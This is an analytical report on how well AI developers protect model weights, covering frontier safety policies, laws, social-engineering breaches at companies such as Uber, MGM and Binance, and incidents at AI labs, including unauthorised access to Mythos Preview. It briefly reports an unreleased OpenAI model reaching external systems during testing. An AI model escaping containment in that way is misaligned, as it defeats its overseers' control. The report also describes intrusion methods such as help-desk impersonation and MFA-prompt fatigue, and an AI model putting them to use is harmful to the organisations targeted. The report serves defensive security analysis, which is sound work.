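Other developers' policies vary in how precisely they describe an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND security levels for different capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describe attackers in their own terms. The table compares these 2025 texts with Anthropic's standard. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026),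 so the table may not match their latest wording.

| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders who can't get access to weights systems | States that target it, about ten similar groups, insiders who can get such access | Weights |
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, up to level 4 for ones that could automate AI research | Depends on the level | Weights |
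| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None by name | High-risk models |
| xAI | Motivated attackers who are not states | States, by implication | Critical information about models |
| Meta | None by name | None by name | High-risk models |

Any of the five that plans for states also plans for criminals. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to planning for too weak an attacker. A lab that only met RAND's level 2 would be unprepared for Lapsus$, which offered more money than that level assumes and advertised for insiders. But the levels are minimums, and Google may well do more.

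OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe. It describes OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and says that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI's August 2026 changes responded to a different kind of threat: an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company then tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems. OpenAI made these changes to contain a model, but they could also limit an intruder using a researcher's account, since he would inherit the researcher's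 narrower permissions. They would not stop him from getting the account.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law names no type of attacker beyond that distinction and sets no level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a fairly weak defence. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a teenager who copied a model and did nothing with it under this rule.

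The EU's AI Act goes further and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, such as criminals. Companies need to include states only if they expect states to attack them. A signatory that planned only for intelligence services would therefore break the Code.

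The Code also calls for measures directly relevant to low-skill attackers, such as MFA and background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. It mentions social engineering, but its remedy is to filter emails for suspicious links and attachments, which would not stop a phone call to a help desk or a bribe.

The Code calls for protection against insiders, but Anthropic's scaling policy excludes those who have access to weights. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is breaking its commitment, because it deals with legal requirements in separate documents and doesn't intend the policy to cover them all. Even so, a standard with that exclusion would satisfy the Code only on a generous reading.

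### How secure the labs are now

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This objection is serious because someone outside a company can learn whether it has a policy on hardware keys, but can't easily learn how many accounts are exempt from it.

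Anthropic's own documents make the estimate plausible in one respect. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes those who can reach the weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting level 3, despite the matching numbers. Anthropic may still have some defence against these insiders, because requiring a second person's approval restrains an employee with access even if the standard doesn't cover her.

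Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, has the same limits. The security blog rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company said no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack chains. This is some evidence about Anthropic's own security, since the admission is embarrassing, but weaker evidence about its rivals, whose systems it presumably can't inspect. The report again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which six, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether the hardware keys or the limits on data transfers have exceptions.

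The company also expects security to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. As the company makes its models harder to misuse through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Someone with full access could check these claims. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see a nearly unredacted report and publish their opinion of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request such a review, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report. He was generally impressed by how much the company disclosed, but not by its decision to keep ASL-3 security when it had an internal model more capable than any it had released. So the public estimates come either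 from outsiders who can't see the systems or from a company describing itself. "About level 3" is a reasonable guess, but it isn't enough to conclude that either lab can keep out a determined criminal group.

### Which assets and people the policies miss

These documents fall short mostly in which assets and people they cover. Anthropic's standard protects weights because its policy is about catastrophes, and a stolen model without safeguards could contribute to one. The policy doesn't cover leaks of customers' conversations, however much they harm the customers, because they couldn't contribute to a catastrophe. The treatment of unpublished research methods is less clear. RAND ranks them among the most strategically valuable assets in AI, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included limits on which employees could see training techniques. But the company called those plans non-binding, and the ten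 controls in its February report are mainly about weights.

The other assets may still be well protected despite the omission. Anthropic reports that its programme broadly follows general security standards such as ISO 27001, which apply to much more than model weights. Some of its controls also protect the whole company. For instance, employees' devices can run only approved software, which would hinder an attacker who tricked someone into opening a malicious file. But Anthropic doesn't set public targets and deadlines for these general protections, as it does for catastrophic risks.

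The roadmap itself is an asset that a low-skill attacker might reach. Anthropic removed details from the public version partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its current protections, but it shares the full version with all full-time employees. Anyone who took over an ordinary employee's account might be able to read the removed details and use them to plan a better attack. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced this exposure for its Risk Reports by guaranteeing the complete text to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, and it gave the company's growth as one reason. The October roadmap still goes to all full-time employees.

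Contractors are the largest group of people whom these policies only partly cover. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that for about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside workers who rate its answers. There were roughly 50,000 of these workers, according to rud.is, and only the firms that supplied them had vetted them. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The lapse gave no one access to the model's weights, so Anthropic could have fully met a standard for protecting weights throughout. Some contractors also obtained a key to the restricted model Mythos Preview.

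Anthropic's February report also leaves out account recovery. It explains that hardware keys reduce the risk from fake login pages, but not how staff verify a caller who has lost a key. Its six categories of attack include compromised devices, supply chains and physical break-ins, but not social engineering, which could be the first step in several of them. Companies have good reason to keep some details of account recovery private, since a published procedure would help an impostor prepare. They could still commit to a rule that is safe to publish, such as never resetting an account based on a phone call alone.

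## Break-ins by unsophisticated groups at large companies

AI developers publish little about how their staff verify the identity of a caller who reports losing a login key. Companies in other industries have lost hundreds of millions of dollars because attackers got past this or a similar check. The Cyber Safety Review Board's 2023 review of Lapsus$ and related groups is still the fullest account of such attacks.

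### What the Lapsus$ review found

The Board interviewed or took written answers from nearly 40 organisations and people, including victims, security companies and police forces, and read about 130 public sources. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, and it left many victims unnamed. It gave up trying to separate Lapsus$ from other groups with similar methods, because members moved between groups and experts disagreed about who had done what. Its findings therefore cover several groups.

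Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. It ran a public Telegram channel where tens of thousands of followers could read about its thefts and vote on its next target. The group said it only wanted money, but researchers suspected that it also enjoyed the fame and had political motives for attacking Brazil's health ministry. The FBI had found no evidence that anyone had paid it a ransom, though other experts thought some victims had. According to Lanterman (2023), one member, an 18-year-old from Oxford, leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail. Low expected profits may not deter people who behave like this.

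The Board found that a few thousand dollars' worth of stolen logins could be enough to launch an attack on a well-defended company. Attackers also got in through personal computers that companies let employees use for work. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts. Some attackers registered their own devices for MFA so they could approve later login prompts themselves. Lapsus$ also joined the channels where victims were discussing how to respond, and once took over a shared screen and deleted systems while the victim watched. Most of the tools were public, but using them takes technical skill as well as the ability to deceive people over the phone.

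Some members could get private data without breaking into the company that held it. US law lets online services hand over a customer's data immediately when police report an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life. Attackers sent fake requests with police logos from hacked government email accounts, and researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains used for this. An employee at an AI company who believed a fake request could also give an attacker a customer's conversations, and login controls would not prevent it.

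The Board found that the companies that withstood Lapsus$ had several layers of defence, so one mistake didn't expose everything. Logins that used an app or a hardware key held up better than those that used text messages, and keys built to the FIDO2 standard held up best. Some companies required employees to answer phone prompts by entering a number shown on the login screen, so someone half asleep couldn't approve a login by reflex. The companies that coped best also noticed odd account activity quickly and had a rehearsed response plan, with a separate communication channel that the attackers couldn't read. Expensive security software on employees' computers did little to protect accounts against deception.

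These comparisons are suggestive, but the Board does not count how many companies with each kind of login resisted attacks and how many were breached. A company that buys hardware keys for everyone has probably also patched its servers and trained its staff, so its resistance to break-ins may be due to general competence at security rather than the keys.

The Board recommended that companies stop using text messages and phone calls for login codes, and eventually stop using passwords. Employees should have to prove their identity again, using a phishing-resistant method, before each sensitive action, such as making themselves an administrator. Companies should require suppliers by contract to meet security standards similar to their own. Staff should get short, regular lessons on current tricks, perhaps monthly, and governments should fund programmes that steer teenagers away from computer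 crime.

Its most detailed advice on checking identity was for phone companies, which it said should let customers lock their numbers against SIM swaps. If someone without good enough proof of identity asks for a swap, the company could wait up to 24 hours, notify the account holder and let him reject the request. Someone asking online or by phone could show proof of identity on a video call, or else wait at least 24 hours. An AI developer's help desk has much the same problem and could use the same delay. A researcher who really had lost a key would go a day without access, which is reasonable for an account that can reach unpublished work. One victim had already started checking employees by video before resetting their MFA, although video is probably a weaker check now that AI can fake a face.

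### Where four break-ins could have stopped

In July 2020 a 17-year-old in Florida and his accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to advertise a bitcoin scam. The *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020), by New York's Department of Financial Services, describes how callers posing as Twitter's IT help desk phoned employees about problems with the remote-access system. Such problems were common because staff had recently started working from home. The callers directed employees to a copy of the login page and entered each password on the real page as it arrived. This sent a prompt to the employee's phone, and some employees approved it. Others were suspicious and reported the calls.

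The first account the attackers took could not control other people's Twitter accounts. They used it to read internal pages and find out which employees had tools that could, then phoned some of them. A hardware key would have stopped the attack at the fake page. Failing that, a quick warning to all staff after the first reports might have prepared the employees the attackers called next. Former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 staff and contractors had access to the tools. The scam brought in only about $118,000, but the attackers could tweet as some of the most influential people in the world and could have done far more damage.

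The attack on Uber in September 2022 started with a contractor's password, which Uber thought the attacker had probably bought after malware infected the contractor's own device. His repeated login attempts sent the contractor approval prompts, and the contractor eventually accepted one. A cap on repeated prompts, or a prompt that required a number from the login screen, might have stopped him there. Once inside, he obtained powerful credentials from a script on a badly configured shared drive, according to an analysis by the security company CyberArk that the Board cites. Securing those credentials would have left him with little more than a contractor's access.

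The hacker who broke into Uber downloaded internal chat messages and information from an invoice management tool, and saw outside researchers' reports of security flaws. Uber locked its code to prevent changes and made all its employees log in again. Prosecutors in London later put the damage at nearly $3 million. An AI developer's internal chat messages alone might be worth more than that.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) noted that attacks in September 2023, a month after the Lapsus$ report came out, had reinforced that report's findings. That month, attackers crippled the casino company MGM Resorts. MGM has not explained in its filings how they got in. According to the usual account, which comes from the criminals' side, a caller found an employee's details on LinkedIn and fooled the help desk in about ten minutes. This is plausible, because the login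 company Okta had warned less than two weeks earlier that callers were persuading its customers' help desks to reset MFA for their most powerful administrators. MGM told investors that the attack had cost about $100 million in earnings, plus up to $10 million for consultants, lawyers and similar expenses. Caesars, another casino company, disclosed that attackers had deceived an outside IT support firm and copied its loyalty-programme database. Caesars reportedly paid them about $15 million.

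If the usual account is right, MGM had its best chance to stop the attack during the phone call. The help desk could have hung up and called the employee back on a number already on file, or asked the employee's manager to confirm the request. It could also have refused to reset administrator accounts by phone. Few people have such powerful accounts, so requiring them to prove their identity in person would be a small burden on a company.

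The British retailer Marks and Spencer lost even more after an attack in April 2025. It stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose roughly £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had got in through impersonation involving a third party. The company has not published enough to identify which decision let them in. But a company that lets an outside firm reset its employees' accounts depends on that firm's staff to recognise an impostor, and they may never have met the employee being impersonated.

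Another British retailer, the Co-op, was attacked at about the same time and shut down parts of its own network, apparently before the attackers could encrypt it. The attackers still stole personal data on 6.5 million members, and the attack reduced the Co-op's profit by about £80 million over half a year. Disconnecting quickly is better at protecting systems than at preventing data theft, so the earlier decisions matter more for an AI developer, whose main worry is that attackers will copy its models.

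The four cases also differ in who made the mistake. At Twitter and Uber, the people whose accounts the attackers took had approved a login themselves. If an attacker persuades a help desk to reset an account, its owner may not know until later. Training every researcher to spot suspicious calls would not prevent such a reset.

### The phone campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Security researchers link the attacks on MGM and Marks and Spencer to Scattered Spider, their name for a loose set of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. In a US criminal complaint unsealed in September 2025, prosecutors allege that a 19-year-old British man took part in about 120 of the group's break-ins over three years, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. The alleged targets included the US federal court system, whose help desk reset a password for a caller. The group allegedly used much the same methods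 as Lapsus$ but made far more money.

ShinyHunters, an extortion group whose name several sets of hackers seem to share, targeted customer databases. In June 2025 Google's security researchers described calls in which someone posing as IT support asked an employee to connect a tampered version of a genuine bulk-export tool to the company's account with Salesforce, a supplier of customer databases. Once the employee approved the connection, the attackers could copy the records. Google later disclosed that one of its own Salesforce databases was among the targets.

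Hardware keys would not have stopped this, because the employee was logged in to the genuine site and gave the permission himself. A company could have prevented it by letting only administrators connect new applications, or by limiting how many records one account can export. AI developers face a similar decision whenever an employee wants to connect an outside tool to internal chat, documents or code.

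In January 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described a further wave of calls under the ShinyHunters name. The callers claimed that the company was updating its MFA settings and sent employees to a fake login page, where they collected passwords and codes. They then registered their own devices for MFA. Phishing-resistant logins such as hardware keys would have stopped this attack but not the 2025 one under the same name, so a lab that relied on keys alone would still be open to the earlier method.

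### A state that used the same tricks

In October 2026 attackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, sets out the exchange's own account of how the attackers did it:

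- In June, a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Someone familiar with the case said it had appeared in a search advertisement above the genuine version. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, had a video interview with the supposed head of an invented company. The engineer then downloaded code that infected the computer.
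- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the machines of two wallet developers, including the one from June.
- On 29 October, they launched the theft from the second wallet developer's computer, with credentials stolen from the first.

The attackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and kept taking other cryptocurrencies for nearly four hours. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop them completely, and Binance had to invent a procedure for revoking the permissions they had given themselves. Binance's efforts led to about $2.85 billion being frozen.

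Binance could have stopped this attack at several points. It could have blocked unapproved software on engineers' computers and kept the AI tool from carrying one engineer's access over to another's machine. After June, it could have treated the wallet team as a known target and moved its work to separate computers, since the attackers would still know each person's role after a password change. The last step, the transfers, is the most relevant to model weights. Binance has not said whether the transfers needed two people's approval, but the attackers had two people's access and used it from one computer. Two-person authorisation protects weights only if each person has to approve on a separate device, using something physical that an intruder on the network can't operate.

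The simple first step was typical of North Korean thefts. In 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024), attackers sent their target a malicious program disguised as a test for job applicants. In 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit after compromising a developer's laptop at one of its suppliers (Gerut, 2026). They also run much smaller frauds. In one campaign reported by The Record, 31 hackers in six teams sent software developers fake job offers and used generative AI to refine their malware and invent employers.

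The Binance attackers differed from Lapsus$ mainly in what they did after the first deception. They spent more than four months on the operation and destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that they, or the launderers they sold to, then used automated transfers to move the money through about 12,000 wallets. Lapsus$ sometimes took whatever was easiest to reach, and the Board heard of at least one case in which attackers lost their access because they boasted about it before they had finished copying.

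A lab therefore can't tell from a fake recruiter or a strange phone call whether it is dealing with a teenager or a government. This weakens the case for treating basic access controls as protection against amateurs only, because a state capable of sophisticated attacks may still choose a simple one. The Board had already found that states were copying the criminals' practice of attacking a company through its outsourcing firms.

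But North Korea is an unusual state, because it steals money openly enough that the FBI can name it within days, and publicity doesn't seem to deter it. A spy service that wants access to an AI developer's research for years has more to lose if an employee gets suspicious, and might prefer to exploit a software flaw that nobody notices. Binance also partly resisted the attackers' first step and still lost billions, so a lab that protects itself only against Lapsus$'s version of these tricks would be poorly prepared for a patient attacker.

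### How common these routes are

Deception isn't the main way into companies, although individual cases can make it look that way. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. *M-Trends 2026* draws on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. SecurityWeek and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* give Mandiant's figures by route of entry. The two datasets sort attacks differently, so the table leaves a gap where one has no matching figure.

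| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing of all kinds | 16% | |
| Phishing by phone call | | 11% |
| Phishing by email | | 6% |
| Pretexting, or winning trust with an invented story | 6% | |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access left over from an earlier break-in | | 10% |

Software flaws rank first in both datasets, at about twice the rate of phishing in Verizon's and about three times the rate of phishing by phone in Mandiant's. These figures are a fair argument for labs to spend more on patching than on help desks, but they are averages over all sorts of organisations, many of which patch slowly. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that the median fix took 43 days. A lab that patches within hours removes many of those openings,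 so deception would probably make up a larger share of the attacks that still work on it.

Voice phishing is also becoming more common relative to email phishing. Email phishing fell from 22 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, people fell for calls and text messages about 40 per cent more often than for emails, although this rests on just 35 simulated campaigns. IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations found voice or text-message phishing in 17 per cent of attacks and other social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13 per cent. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that these cost an average of $5.29 million and $5.23 million respectively. Both figures are far below the losses at MGM or Marks and Spencer, which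 are famous partly because they were so large.

Classifying breaches by their first step can also hide deception. Uber's attacker used a stolen password, so an analyst might file the case under stolen credentials, even though he got in only because he wore the contractor down. Verizon also reports a broader measure, that a person's action played some part in 62 per cent of breaches, but this includes ordinary mistakes. Third parties had a role in 48 per cent of breaches, up by 60 per cent in a year, which matters for developers with many suppliers.

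None of these routes shows who the attacker was, but Verizon does report motives by industry. Espionage was a motive in 2 or 3 per cent of breaches in healthcare and finance, 15 per cent in manufacturing and 21 per cent in education. Like AI developers, manufacturers and universities hold designs and research that a foreign government could use, so a lab should probably expect more spies than a bank does. Even in manufacturing and education, money was the motive in more than three-quarters of breaches.

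### What the public record leaves out

Companies rarely announce the calls their help desks refuse. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, a number it published while explaining the one that succeeded. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX took it to mean that the exchange was "just getting barraged". One success in 58 is not a meaningful success rate, because a crude message to an engineer is hardly comparable to a four-month operation. Most victims publish no such number, so their cases can't be used to estimate how likely a single phone call is to succeed. A company with excellent controls might also have no public case to learn from.

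The public record over-represents attackers who want attention or can't avoid it. Lapsus$ advertised its break-ins on Telegram and was so open about its methods that the Board could study them unusually clearly. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, and an attack that closes a casino or a shop can't stay secret. These cases therefore don't show that teenagers break into companies more often than governments do. They are better evidence that large security budgets don't reliably keep such people out, because several real examples are enough to show that, however many other attacks stayed hidden.

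Victims are also selective about what they disclose. Verizon complains of a "culture of secrecy" around incidents, and companies told the Board that they worried about lawsuits, regulators and their reputations. A company that has lost a lot of money also has a reason to call its attackers sophisticated, since customers may forgive a sophisticated attack more easily than a careless password reset. Criminals may exaggerate how easy a break-in was, and the story of the ten-minute call to MGM might be an example. Court records are more reliable on such details, but they exist only for people the police have found.

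Quiet thefts by states are the hardest to count. In the cases Mandiant investigated, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases, and the espionage figure leaves out spies who were never caught. In about a third of all Mandiant's cases, according to SecurityWeek, the victim learned of the break-in from an outsider. North Korea's thefts are easier to count than those of other states because cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers and its owners notice when it is gone. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may have nothing to notice except the transfer itself.

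## Security incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

Few break-ins at AI developers are public, and in several of those, nobody has explained how the intruder got in. A dozen of the better-known cases from 2022 to 2026 range from a leaked image generator to a recorder hidden in a conference room. The case that best fits the concern about low-skill attackers occurred in April 2026, when members of an online chat group used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

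### How outsiders came to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. In tests it had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for some of them. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations.

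On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced. The group, which collected information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on the chat service Discord, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. The group also had to find the model, and guessed its web address from data on how Anthropic had named and organised earlier models. Hackers had recently stolen that data from Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers.

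At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" to the model through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier. The contractor's credentials, the guessed address and the link to Mercor all come from Bloomberg, which presumably relied heavily on what the group said about itself. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* relayed a member's claim to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but the demonstration was of Mythos, so this claim rests on the member's word. The Next Web's later article on contractors and missing bioweapon filters said that some contractors had obtained a key to Mythos Preview. That may be the same incident, in which case it supports Bloomberg's report that a contractor was involved.

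The accounts mostly agree on the dates. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) dates the group's access to February, but also to the day of the model's debut. The debut was in April, so February is almost certainly a mistake. If the group told the truth, it used the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's story appeared. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access when the story was published, which suggests that Anthropic had not noticed.

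The group said it had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, it chose these tasks to avoid attention. Monitoring for dangerous requests would miss such a group, but monitoring who logs in, and from which devices, might catch it.

Nobody seems to have been tricked, and the last steps took little technical skill. If Bloomberg is right, the more serious failure was that credentials issued for one job also worked on a model outside that job, since an unpublished web address is a weak barrier. Anthropic or its supplier could have limited each restricted model to a list of approved accounts. They could also have accepted logins only from approved devices, which would have made one person's credentials much less useful to the rest of the group. MFA alone would have helped little, because the contractor could have approved the login prompts.

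David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a one in a thousand chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. This is another inference from a weak attacker's success to a strong one's, and he offered no separate evidence for it.

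### The breach at Mercor

The attackers who broke into Mercor needed more skill than the Discord group. They got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from companies using LiteLLM by adding malicious code to it. Attackers using the name Lapsus$ then broke into Mercor and took an estimated four terabytes of data. It is unclear whether they were connected to the teenagers who used that name in 2022, and a newsletter is weak evidence for who carried out each part of the attack.

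The stolen data reportedly included internal messages, source code, passport scans and video interviews with contractors. Some of this would help an impostor deceive a help desk, even one that checks callers by passport or on video, because the impostor could copy the passports and imitate the contractors. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, Tom's Hardware reported, but the stolen data could still be used.

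The Discord group apparently used information that more capable criminals had already stolen, and did none of this work itself. The attackers in the Lapsus$ review similarly bought stolen passwords. When a lab estimates what an amateur can do, it should therefore include any information about the lab and its suppliers that is already circulating.

### OpenAI's forum and Mixpanel

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and obtained details about its technology. The New York Times, which made the breach public in July 2024, reported that the intruder read discussions in an online employee forum but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives had told staff in April 2023. OpenAI did not tell the public because the hacker had not stolen customer data, according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*. Fortune (2024) reported that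 the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government.

OpenAI has never explained how the intruder got into the forum, so it is unclear whether social engineering was involved. The company attributed the break-in to a private individual, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, responded with a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

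The breach at Mixpanel is the clearest case in which attackers seem to have deceived someone. Mixpanel's software tracks how people use websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where outside developers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker exported the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the attacker did not get chats, passwords, access keys or payment details.

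Mixpanel said it had detected a "smishing campaign" (phishing by text message) on 8 November, so the break-in very likely began with a text to one or more employees. The company did not publish what the messages asked for or how many people fell for them, so it is hard to tell whether a hardware key would have stopped the attack. The stolen data was not very sensitive. A criminal would mainly use it for further phishing, since it shows which people have OpenAI accounts and where they work or live.

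### Security companies that broke in

Hacktron broke into OpenAI on 25 July 2026, according to a passage by the company that Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes. The break-in is sometimes dated to September, when the company published its account. The team was three researchers in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) explains that they used Claude Opus 5 and found a login flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login open many services. They took over several employees' accounts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

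The shared login made the public forum a route to the company's code, though a forum would normally be a low security priority. Better training or stricter account recovery would have made no difference.

The second company, Cathedral, was only a few months old when it got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office under Elon Musk, had founded it to sell AI security tools. The Washington Post reported in October 2026 that Cathedral's AI agents had gained access within 12 hours while working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. They used a flaw in sales and administration software that Anthropic had bought from another company. Cathedral read meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, some of which discussed advanced AI models.

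Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed its significance. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the fullest account, reports that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic said that the researchers reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' business contact details, but no conversations with Claude, model code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty's rules, while Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible.

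Both sides have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, thought that connecting outside software was a common and difficult problem, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. If the messages about advanced models describe unpublished methods, they are a more serious loss than salary details, and Anthropic's assurance about code and weights doesn't cover them.

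An unnamed government official drew the usual conclusion, that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. That description of the attackers is misleading because Cathedral, though young, was well funded and skilled. It had raised $160 million, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, and had contracts with at least three federal agencies.

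### Leaked weights

Three sets of model weights leaked between 2022 and early 2024. The first belonged to NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022 it announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and its image model was soon circulating online with much of its source code. The company did not say who the intruder was or how they got in.

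Meta lost control of its Llama models in March 2023 without any break-in. It had offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, on condition that they did not share them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The most likely source is someone Meta had approved, although nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at the usual precision, small enough for one person to copy to a home computer.

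In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model that turned out to come from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leaked file to its source. A watermark might deter a customer's employee who thinks about it beforehand, but it doesn't help recover the model after a leak.

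Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their models to outsiders and relied on them to follow the rules, which is very different from having a model stolen from the developer's own servers. Two-person authorisation and egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a network, would not have helped, because the recipients were entitled to download the files. A lab that offers its best models only through an online service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, has already removed this route, the easiest way to obtain the weights. None of the victims in the 2025 and 2026 cases has reported losing weights.

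### Employees accused of taking secrets

The best-documented insider theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and data centres that Google uses to train AI. Prosecutors showed that he avoided detection by pasting the contents into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working on Chinese AI ventures, one of which he had founded. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Google discovered the uploads only after it learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

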